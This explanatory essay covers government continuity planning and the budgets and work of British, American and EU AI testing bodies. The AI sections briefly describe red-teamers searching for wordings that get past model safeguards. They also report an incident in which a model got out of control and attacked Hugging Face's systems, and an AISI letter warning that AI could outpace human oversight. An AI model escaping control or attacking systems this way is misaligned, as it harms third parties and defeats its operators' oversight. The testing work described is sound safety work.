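In May 1992 the journalist Ted Gup described the bunker in the Washington Post. Because much of its protection came from secrecy, the article made it nearly useless, and the government gave it up in 1995. Few people had known about the bunker, so few could ask whether it was still worth keeping.

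Other reductions came with the end of the Cold War. From February 1961 until July 1990, the US Air Force always had a general in the air, aboard a plane from which he could command the nuclear forces. After that, the planes waited on the ground, ready to take off. This kept most of the capability at a lower cost, but left the risk that an attack would come too quickly for the planes to take off.

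### Britain's care and maintenance

Britain made a larger cut in January 1968, after devaluing the pound. The government announced that it would reduce civil defence to "care and maintenance", which meant maintaining some buildings and equipment but giving up most of the organisation that would have used them. It disbanded the Auxiliary Fire Service and the Civil Defence Corps, a volunteer body that had 330,000 members in 1956. It also closed nearly half of the roughly 1,560 small posts from which volunteers would have reported nuclear explosions and fallout.

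The British government kept its war headquarters, a former quarry under Wiltshire with room for about 4,000 people, in reserve until 2004.

Care and maintenance makes sense if the warning before an emergency is longer than the time needed to rebuild what is missing. A dry tunnel with a working generator can be left unused for years, but a volunteer corps would have to be rebuilt, so Britain was relying on a long period of rising tension before any war. No war came, and because ministers had announced this assumption in Parliament, it was at least open to challenge.

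Reversing the decision was harder than making it. The government began to expand civil defence again in 1980 and planned a national exercise, Hard Rock, for 1982, but cancelled it after around twenty county councils refused to take part. The councils objected to nuclear weapons policy, so their refusal doesn't show that they had lost the skills. However, local councils would have had to supply much of the staff, and the government had wrongly assumed that they would still cooperate.

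### From 11 September to the directives

In October 1998 President Clinton signed a secret directive that put FEMA in charge of continuity planning across the executive branch. According to FEMA officials, the directive gave agencies a year to produce plans. The first full test came two years after that deadline.

On 11 September 2001, the White House ordered continuity measures shortly before 10 a.m., more than an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. Helicopters took congressional leaders to Mount Weather. The chain of command survived intact, but President Bush, aboard Air Force One, was hard to reach for part of the morning. Calls to the shelter under the White House kept cutting off, and he couldn't reach some senior officials for a time. The official commission on the attacks later recorded his frustration.

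The government then put its plans into continuous use. The Washington Post reported in March 2002 that about 100 senior civilian officials were rotating through secret sites outside the capital, where they lived and worked. This was the most demanding form of readiness, because it took officials away from their ordinary work.

A presidential directive of May 2007 replaced the 1998 policy and aimed to preserve constitutional government and a set of national essential functions. *FCD 1*, the rulebook that followed in 2008, directed agencies to build continuity into their daily operations. A July 2016 directive kept the same goal and is the basis for FEMA's current rules. These rules encourage agencies to spread essential work across several regions at all times, so that losing one site doesn't stop it. Unlike a team waiting for an emergency, distributed staff also get practice every day.

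### What the plans contained

GAO's *Continuity of Operations* (2004) examined 34 plans that large civilian agencies and some of their branches had in place in October 2002. Three of the 23 largest agencies still had no plan, three years after the deadline. Five of the 34 plans listed no essential functions, and the rest listed between 3 and 399. One department included writing speeches for its secretary but left out nine of its ten programmes with a high impact on the public. Across the agencies, the plans omitted 20 of 38 such programmes, which the White House budget office had already identified in 1999 while preparing for the millennium computer bug.

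The table shows how many plans met some of FEMA's other requirements.

| Requirement | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names successors to the agency's head | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Ranks essential functions by priority | 13 | 2 | 19 |
| Documents a backup site | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Shows that the site has enough space and equipment | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Provides two independent communication channels | 25 | 2 | 7 |
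| Explains how to reach vital computer systems through them | 3 | 4 | 27 |
| Explains how staff will get at vital records | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| Requires training for potential successors | 0 | 7 | 27 |
| Documents yearly tests, including at the backup site | 3 | 10 | 21 |

Most agencies had named a successor and found a building, but hardly any could show that the building was large enough or that the successor knew what to do. GAO was judging documents, so some agencies may have been better prepared than their paperwork suggested. Still, a surviving deputy might have nothing but that paperwork to work from in the kind of emergency the plans were for.

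After the September 2001 attacks, FEMA cancelled a governmentwide exercise it had planned for 2002. Until 2003 its continuity team had about 13 people, who had to oversee every other agency as well as write FEMA's plan. By the end of 2003 the team had filled 31 of 42 authorised posts. Government Executive's *Lawmakers, GAO call for better continuity of operations planning* (2004) reported that GAO's Linda Koontz told Congress at a hearing that April there was "no assurance" that agencies were prepared. GAO's *Continuity of Operations* (2005) found that the plans had improved but agencies still needed better oversight.

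### How readiness decays

Unlike medicine, a list of emergency staff has no expiry date, so an outdated list looks just like a current one. If a fifth of the names on the hypothetical agency's list become useless each year as people move, retire or change their phone numbers, the expected turnout falls below the necessary 63 after about six months, even though the agency still has a plan, a site and a list of 100 names.

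Successors lose readiness in the same way. When a gunman shot President Reagan in March 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig, one of the most senior people in the line of succession, told reporters on television that he came next after the vice president. By law, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate came before him. The mistake had no serious consequences.

FEMA's testing schedule limits how long each continuity capability can go without a test. Agencies must test their contact lists every month, their communications every quarter, and their backup power, access to records and recovery of computer systems every year. They must demonstrate their most critical functions in exercises every year and other essential functions every two years. Agencies also send FEMA a status report each month and a self-assessment each quarter, and FEMA evaluates each agency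 every two years.

This system is much better than the one GAO examined, provided that agencies follow it. Self-assessments are an obvious weakness because agencies judge their own readiness. Scheduled exercises are also weak tests, because staff can pack the night before, the roads are open and nobody is worried about their children. An unannounced test on a Friday evening would give a better estimate of how many people would come.

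Continuity planners have one advantage over planners for pandemics or asteroids because small disruptions are common. Snow closed federal offices in Denver for three days in March 2003, and asbestos contaminated the Interior Department's headquarters. Such events let agencies use their plans for real, but they test one agency at a time. If the whole capital became unusable, dozens of agencies would want the same roads, hotels and telephone lines, and possibly the same buildings. FEMA allows agencies to share a backup site but warns them not to overcommit it. Britain's contracts for emergency masks failed in 2020 for a similar reason.

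### What secrecy protects

No published total exists for US spending on continuity of government. The reported cost of building the Greenbrier bunker is public because the site is now a tourist attraction, and FEMA's budget shows some spending on facilities at Mount Weather. The cost of military command posts and classified communications is mostly secret. Agencies pay for much of the rest, such as spare offices, data copies and training days, from their ordinary budgets, where it is hard to separate from everyday spending.

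Some of this secrecy is necessary, because an enemy who knows where the successors will gather can attack that place too. Secrecy also protects the funding, since legislators looking for savings can't cut a bunker they don't know about. The Greenbrier bunker, for example, lasted through thirty years of budget disputes.

The same secrecy kept auditors from checking basic facts. FEMA officials told GAO that the agency had lacked the legal authority to oversee other agencies' plans more actively. GAO thought FEMA had that authority, but the 1998 directive that would have settled the matter was Top Secret. The auditors asked the National Security Council for a copy and hadn't received one by the time they reported. In 2002, congressional leaders complained that the White House hadn't told them about the officials at the secret sites.

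Even the existence of a policy can be hard to trace. *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, explains that presidential directives have the same legal force as executive orders but that presidents don't have to publish them. EPIC counted 25 national security memoranda under President Biden, and the Federation of American Scientists' list also stops at 25. Yet a later executive order refers to Biden's memorandum number 32, which sets national continuity policy.

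There is much less reason to hide how well continuity plans work than to hide where the sites are. Congress could scrutinize the plans more closely without giving away locations. GAO's table of 34 plans revealed nothing that would help an attacker find a bunker, and FEMA could publish similar totals every year, such as the share of essential functions that agencies restored within 12 hours in an exercise. Committees could see the costs in private.

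### Changes in 2025 and 2026

President Biden signed memorandum 32 on 19 January 2025, his last full day in office, and the White House revoked five of the eight sections of a 2020 order on continuity the same day. Two months later, President Trump ordered a review of all national continuity policies, including memorandum 32. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which also shifted preparedness towards the states, gave the national security adviser 180 days to recommend changes. It requires the adviser to publish a national resilience strategy but does not require the adviser to publish the recommendations on continuity.

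The order criticised the government for planning through "overlapping and overbroad" functions and asked the homeland security secretary to propose changes within a year. One agency has 399 essential functions, which is a good reason for a shorter list. But planners need some list of functions to work out how many people and sites to keep ready. States can't take over this part of preparedness, because no governor can command the armed forces or run the Treasury.

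The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FEMA Review Council Report, Like President Trump, Is Out of Touch* says FEMA has lost a third of its workforce, including many senior experts. The group campaigns against the administration's policies, and its agency-wide figure doesn't show how many continuity specialists left. A Trump-appointed review council approved its final report in May 2026. PBS's *Trump-appointed FEMA review board reveals recommendations for changing the agency* reports that the council seemed to have dropped an earlier proposal to halve the workforce. It recommended reassessing staffing instead. At least half of the council's recommendations need action by Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026).

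By September FEMA was rebuilding (Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*). That month its administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as coordinating emergency services to protect "life, property, and continuity of operations" (Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). The new wording keeps continuity within FEMA's mission, but it still takes experienced people to read the monthly reports and carry out the two-yearly evaluations.

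### Replacing Congress

The Greenbrier could have sheltered members of Congress, but Congress would still have needed a way to replace any who died. In most states the governor can appoint a new senator immediately. The Constitution requires vacancies in the House of Representatives to be filled by election, which normally takes months. A 2005 law shortens this to 49 days when the Speaker announces more than 100 vacancies, though states must accept some ballots from soldiers and citizens abroad until about day 60. The House could therefore lack most of its members for longer than the 30 days that agencies plan to spend at their backup sites, whereas the executive branch plans to be working again within 12 hours.

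The House could still meet in the meantime, because its quorum, the minimum number needed to do business, is a majority of living members. If 400 of the 435 died, 18 of the remaining 35 would be enough, and ten of those could pass a bill. Ten could also elect a new Speaker, and if the president and vice president were dead, the law would let that Speaker take over from a Cabinet member acting as president.

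Mass injury could leave the US House of Representatives without a quorum. If 250 of its 435 members were alive but in hospital, the remaining 185 would fall short of the usual quorum of 218. A 2005 House rule allows a smaller quorum after repeated attempts to summon the missing members, but lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution permits it.

A constitutional amendment could allow temporary appointments to the House until elections take place. The House rejected one in 2004 by 353 votes to 63. Opponents wanted to preserve the House's record of seating only elected members, and thought that quick elections would be enough. Supporters replied that Congress might have to vote on a war or emergency spending in the weeks before those elections. Under later proposals, each member would name possible replacements in advance, and the governor would choose among them. That looks like the better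 arrangement, since an appointee serving for two months compromises the principle of election less than a House of 35 acting for the whole country. It would also cost almost nothing to maintain, because the standing capacity would be 435 lists of names that members kept up to date.

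## AI testing bodies in Britain and the United States: how their budgets were set

A public AI testing body is a group of government specialists who examine frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, for dangers to the public. Britain and the United States each founded one in November 2023. Like a continuity team, such a body consists mainly of trained people, but it doesn't need exercises to stay in practice because companies keep releasing new models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs the British body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has tested more than 30 models, or about one a month, according to DSIT's annual report (2026).

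### What the testers do

Both governments rely on voluntary agreements with developers for access to models, and developers often let officials use a model before the public can. The testers look for dangerous abilities. They might ask the model to help plan the production of a pathogen, or give it a practice computer network and see how far it can break in.

They also search for wordings that get past the model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that should make it refuse harmful requests. Other tests examine how a model behaves when it works on its own, such as whether it stays within the limits its operators set. The developer gets the results and can fix weaknesses before release. Ministers and security agencies also get them, because they may have to prepare for what the model makes possible.

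A test can show that a model is dangerous more easily than it can show that one is safe. If testers get working attack code out of a model, the model has that ability. If they don't, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have lacked time or skill. Results also go out of date quickly, because developers update their models and safeguards, and a test that was hard for last year's models may be too easy to reveal anything about this year's.

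A government has several reasons to employ its own testers rather than rely on reports from developers, who run such tests themselves and hire outside firms to run more. A developer loses money if a bad result delays a release. Some tests also draw on secrets that a government won't share with a company, such as which step in making a weapon is the hardest. And when a new model causes alarm, ministers need advice within hours from people who already know how to test it.

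*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, compares AI testing with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet. Neither the British nor the American AI testers can stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in their tests.

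### AISI from the first £100 million

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ministers compared the taskforce to the one that had bought COVID-19 vaccines. Its first aims included both safety and building up Britain's AI industry, and it shifted its focus to the risks over the following months. The government seems never to have published how it arrived at £100 million, such as an estimate of the staff or tests needed.

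The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The government promised to keep the institute's funding at its 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. This was an unusually long commitment for a new body, and it made sense for an employer trying to attract people from well-paid jobs. But it based future budgets on what the institute happened to be spending in its second year.

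In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists the risks it would concentrate on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Four months later the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million. The money was part of £2 billion for a wider plan to promote AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

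That October, DSIT (2025) published the institute's yearly budget, which was £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The only explanation, in a footnote, is that the funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". So officials had used the rule that few people would defend, which is to carry forward roughly last year's spending.

The plan starts with a cut of 9% and then makes no allowance for inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025–26. Some of the £66 million may have covered one-off costs, and DSIT treats all its figures as a guide and can move money between programmes. But the models will be much more capable in 2029, so the cost of testing them seems unlikely to fall.

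The institute's £240 million in the same table is about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT plans to spend on research and development over the four years. For 2026–27 it gets less than a fifth as much as the Met Office, the national weather service. The Met Office's budget rises sharply in one year, which a footnote attributes to a payment due on a new supercomputer.

The budget also understates the AI Security Institute's resources. The institute says it has priority access to more than £1 billion worth of computing equipment, which it would otherwise have to rent. It has more than 100 technical staff, along with policy and operations teams. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, formerly worked at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI.

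### The extra £120 million

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October, four days before the Budget. This is half the institute's four-year settlement of £240 million. The stated purpose is to keep Britain "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks" by testing new systems and developing technical standards. As in 2023, the government said what the money was for but did not explain why that amount was needed.

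The Treasury also didn't say over which years AISI would receive the £120 million. If the money covers the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, AISI's budget will rise to £100 million a year. If it covers four years, starting with the current one, the budget will be £90 million a year. The Treasury did give a period for some smaller sums. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new institute studying AI's economic effects will get £23 million over three years.

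Whether the increase lasts matters more than the difference. A government can spend a large single payment on computing or outside contracts, but it can't responsibly hire permanent staff with money that will run out. The American ventilators bought with pandemic relief money posed the same problem, because the money didn't cover their upkeep.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, which had put governments under pressure to act. In one incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, a model got out of control and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before the increase, a plan to maintain current operations had been in place for about a year.

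Most of the Budget's AI security money went to bodies other than AISI. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes a new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. The unit fills a gap left by testers, who can examine a model before release but can't tell what thousands of copies are doing afterwards. A new biosecurity laboratory will get £100 million, plus up to £200 million in donated credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but the donation gives ministers a small reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models AISI tests.

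### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and the institute published the letter the next day. Their main concern in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the directors' view that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

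They also told him that current safety techniques have serious limitations and that nobody has reliable evidence the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed AI could come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they were highly uncertain about this.

Burnham responded that he wanted the G20 countries to agree on an AI compact while Britain leads the group in 2027. Its principles would include independent verification of how companies develop AI. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

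The specialists took their doubts to the prime minister themselves, and the public could read them the next day. By contrast, Britain's health secretary learned the true condition of the pandemic stockpile only when he asked about it in February 2020. A safety institute benefits when ministers are worried, but the new money had come a month earlier, and a body seeking more would probably have left out the uncertainty.

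That openness depends largely on custom. AISI is part of a government department and has no power to regulate companies. A future minister who disliked its findings could probably stop it from publishing them, as happened in the United States in 2026.

### Three names for the US center

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI in general.

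FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in basic funding in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The 2026 amount is about a hundredth of what Congress voted for the medical stockpile that year. The center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which federal agencies normally use to replace old computer systems.

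Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told a House committee in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said that expert testers could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". Short terms could work well where skills go out of date quickly, but many testers would then expect their next employer to be a company whose models they are testing.

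### Six times or eight times

ABC News puts the British body's budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British body has almost six times the funding.

The main reason is that ABC News counts only the $10 million a year that Congress votes, whereas Transformer adds half of the loan and gets $15 million. They also seem to have used different British figures. The table shows the ratio for each combination, at the October 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound.

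| British budget | Compared with $10 million | Compared with $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million (2026–27) | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |
| £66 million (2025–26) | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |

"About one-eighth" matches the lower British figure without the loan, and "almost six times" matches the higher one with the loan included. The best comparison of what each body can spend this year is £60 million against $15 million, a ratio of a little over five. A ratio of eight better reflects lasting capacity, because the loan has to be repaid. If the center repays it from later appropriations, the loan will only have let it spend that money early. These ratios leave out October's £120 million, which could raise the British budget to about 13 times the American appropriation.

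The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in funding. AISI has more than three times as many people, according to Transformer, so it may have up to twice as much money per person. Some of that money probably goes to research grants and outside contracts.

None of the ratios covers everything the two governments spend on testing AI. Office of Senator Budd (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency to create a separate, classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at cyberattacks. The cost of that work isn't public, but the NSA has far more money than the center. The United States may therefore be testing much more than the center's $10 million suggests, though the additional testing would cover only cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments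 with developers and researchers.

### What Congress might provide

The table lists the sums under discussion for the American center.

| Sum | Status |
|---|---|
| $10 million a year | Voted by Congress for fiscal 2024 to 2026 |
| $10 million over two years | Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund |
| $27 million | Requested by the administration for fiscal 2027 |
| $20 million a year | Authorisation for fiscal 2027 to 2032 in a House bill |
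| $100 million | Authorisation in a draft bill, not introduced as of summer 2026 |

The House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would establish the center in law, so an administration could no longer close it by administrative decision. It would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026.

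Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the figure to $100 million a year and one to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. He acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much money the center needed, but hoped to have a better idea by the time the full House took up the bill. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat also wanted a higher figure.

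Transformer explains that $20 million was the most a House bill could authorise for the center, because the chamber's appropriations committee sets a ceiling for each agency. The sponsor and the leaders of both parties on the committee all thought the figure was too low, but they approved it. The administration had requested $27 million for the first year.

The $100 million appears in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would give the center a much larger job, licensing private auditors and overseeing their work on frontier models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and too few Democrats accepted that provision for the draft to have much chance in the current Congress. The sponsors have since tried to pass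 some of the other provisions separately.

Even a successful bill would only permit spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills for fiscal 2027 on 12 November. The summary in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total of $81.06 billion. It expresses general support for AI research at NIST and two other agencies but doesn't mention the testing center.

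Congress has not settled the final amounts. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the temporary law now funding the government expires on 11 December. Such laws usually continue the previous year's rate of spending, which for the center is $10 million. The center began the financial year in October without knowing whether it would have $10 million, $20 million or nearly $30 million, which makes hiring hard.

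### How the center lost capacity without a budget cut

Congress did not change the center's appropriation in 2026, but the center still became less able to do its work. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days later, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic, Transformer reports. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now does the job in addition to his own.

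In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, so outsiders could no longer see what the testers found. The center continued its testing and research, and in the summer its staff still included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known specialists in AI safety.

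Some test results need to be secret. A full description of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a country may not want others to know what its cyber specialists can do. But the center had also published evaluations of Chinese models, the most recent in May 2026. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House that these evaluations helped American businesses avoid insecure products. He asked the White House to let the center keep publishing where possible and work alongside the NSA. By August, other members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

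In November, ABC News reported that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics fear that political staff will alter or tone down findings that the AI industry dislikes. Supporters say that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement.

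Closeness to political leaders isn't necessarily harmful. AISI's technology chief advises the British prime minister, but AISI publishes much of its work, so people could notice if its public findings stopped matching its tests. The critics currently have the stronger case because of the other changes at the American center, which has no permanent director to defend its conclusions and no published reports to compare them with. Its informal arrangement also doesn't guarantee it a hearing.

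### The response to Mythos

The US government had a chance to use its testers in spring 2026, when it had to decide what to do about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and both went offline. Officials later restored access. They also delayed and then approved a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6.

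Transformer gives the fullest account, relying partly on unnamed sources and other news reports. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work on AI safety, so the publication is likely to favour a stronger testing center. By its account, the center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Fall received a briefing on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

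Several people with access to the president competed to shape the decision, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, a former presidential adviser on AI and several business leaders. Although the Commerce Department formally imposed the controls, the commerce secretary seems to have had less influence than some of the others. The treasury secretary and the chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official argued for terms more favorable to the industry.

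The process for restricting Mythos was poor, although the restriction may have been right and the test results may have had more effect than outsiders could see. NASA's rules specify whom it must notify when an asteroid's chance of impact reaches 1%. By contrast, no rule specified which test result should lead to a restriction on Mythos, who should decide, or what a company had to do to have the restriction lifted. Nobody in the government had a legal duty to listen to the center, so a larger budget alone would not have given it more influence.

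The executive order of 2 June deals with part of this problem by telling the Treasury and the two security agencies to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". In September Trump also asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. As of early November, his administration had not explained how it would check that they did.

Although it is British, AISI seems to have had more practical effect on the same models than the American center. In their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. This is decent evidence that the British tests were useful, but weaker evidence that the American ones weren't, because the center may have reported problems that the companies didn't publish.

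### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, which opened within the European Commission in 2024, had about 125 staff in 2025. Its headcount is comparable to AISI's, but many of its staff are lawyers and policy officials who write guidance, promote the use of AI in Europe and enforce the EU's AI Act. The office has turned to outside contractors for much of the specialised testing, with about €9 million for work on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

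The law gives the Commission powers that the British and American testers lack. It can demand information about a frontier model and access to the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge a fine in court, so the Commission's AI Office needs people who can build a legal case as well as break a safeguard. Developers also have less reason to be candid with the AI Office than with AISI, because the AI Office could use an admitted weakness as evidence against them, while AISI may help them fix it.

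## How large a public AI testing body should be

Neither the British nor the American government has published an estimate of how much AI testing it needs, so outsiders have tried to estimate it themselves, mostly for the American center. They have added up the cost of the center's tasks, matched another country's spending, or compared the cost of reducing AI risk with the harm that would prevent. Their estimates range from $26 million a year to more than $4 trillion, though the largest covers all work on AI risk.

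### Adding up the tasks

In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated what the center would need to do the work that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigns it. A "limited" center, at $26 million a year, could write baseline standards and run basic tests on new American and foreign models. An "equipped" center, at $84 million a year, could do all the assigned work.

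The estimate is mainly a count of staff. It starts with a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, which gives about $350,000 per technical employee. Dividing the cost of each part of the work by $350,000 gives the number of employees that amount would pay for.

| Work of an equipped center | Yearly cost ($ million) | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 | 10 |
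| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running tests | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Total | 52.0 | 148 |

The think tank then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, bringing staff costs to between $57 million and $61 million. Overhead adds 10%, outside contracts add another 10% of the new total, and computing adds 8%. The result is $74 million to $79 million, a little short of $84 million. Reaching that figure would take about one support employee for every four technical ones.

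The estimate may also count some overhead twice. The multiplier of 1.8 comes from the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries at NIST, the center's parent agency, and those costs probably already include much of the overhead. Without the extra 10% for overhead, the total would be $68 million to $72 million. On the other hand, the think tank acknowledges that the flat salary is too low for senior researchers.

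The $84 million is close to the budget of Britain's AISI, about $80 million at the October exchange rate. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the think tank checked its staffing figure against AISI's staffing and based its support ratio partly on it. AISI's budget also mostly continues its earlier spending.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a center with 80 to 150 technical staff. The center would also do its own safety research and warn the president directly in an emergency. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The yearly cost works out to $840,000 to just over $1 million per technical employee, compared with about $570,000 in the other estimate.

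The proposal includes a computing site secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The site would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, but it would take years to build. With the set-up cost spread over ten years, the whole proposal would cost $83 million to $183 million a year. The staff could grow in stages, and the memo suggests an independent review after three years. But a partly secured site would be of little use for the most sensitive tests.

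The two estimates differ largely because they give the center different tasks. The choice of tasks matters just as much within the first estimate. A government that wanted only to develop tests and run them, the two middle rows of the table, would need 109 technical staff and about $55 million to $58 million a year at the same ratios. Adding up tasks is still the best of the three methods, because people can argue about each task separately.

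### Whether 8% is enough for computing

In the rebuilt estimate, 8% for computing is about $5 million a year. How much testing this buys depends on the tests. *Video2World* (2026) describes a benchmark, or standard test, in which AI models write interactive simulations based on videos. It has 222 tasks, and the two most expensive models each cost about $14 per task in fees, or about $3,100 for a full run. At that price, $5 million would buy about 1,600 runs, enough for a center to test 30 models a year on ten such benchmarks, five times each.

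That would be a decent programme, but tasks that take a model days would cost far more. At $200 a task, one run of 222 tasks would cost $44,400, and the same $5 million would buy fewer than four runs per model.

Researchers have found ways to make testing cheaper. *EarlyEval* (2026) presents software that predicts from a model's first steps whether it will succeed, and stops the test once the outcome seems clear. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examines a method that tries many systems on a few tasks, drops the weakest and tests the rest further. On one software benchmark, the method met its target for picking a good system at 6.6% of the cost of testing every system in full.

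These savings are more useful to a company choosing a product than to a safety tester. The tester wants to know whether a particular model can ever do something dangerous, and stopping early could miss a single success after twenty failures, which may be the most important result.

A center without AISI's access to extra computing equipment should probably plan for more than 8%, but doubling the share would cost only about $5 million more a year.

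### How long a test stays useful

The weakest assumption in the Institute for Progress's estimate is that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". If they do, the center could move many of the 70 people who develop tests and standards to other work.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used benchmarks. They called a benchmark saturated when the scores of the five best models were too close to tell apart, given statistical noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old. The share was 55% among benchmarks more than five years old, but the increase with age was not statistically significant.

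Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to help, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with more questions held up better. Those written by experts did too, though this is less certain.

A saturated test can still be useful. A government may only care whether any model can help someone make a weapon, not which model is best. If every leading model passes a test of that ability, the government has a clear answer. But the test can no longer provide reassurance about the next model or show how much further the ability has grown.

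METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had this problem with its best-known measure, which estimates the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of test tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded set "nearly saturated".

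The estimates had also become very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, which left few tasks that could show its limits.

Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because testers have to pay skilled people to do them to find out how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the design work. AI systems might be able to do nearly all the new tasks before the set was finished. The essay predicts that by mid-2027, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier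 will be able to rule out dangerous abilities.

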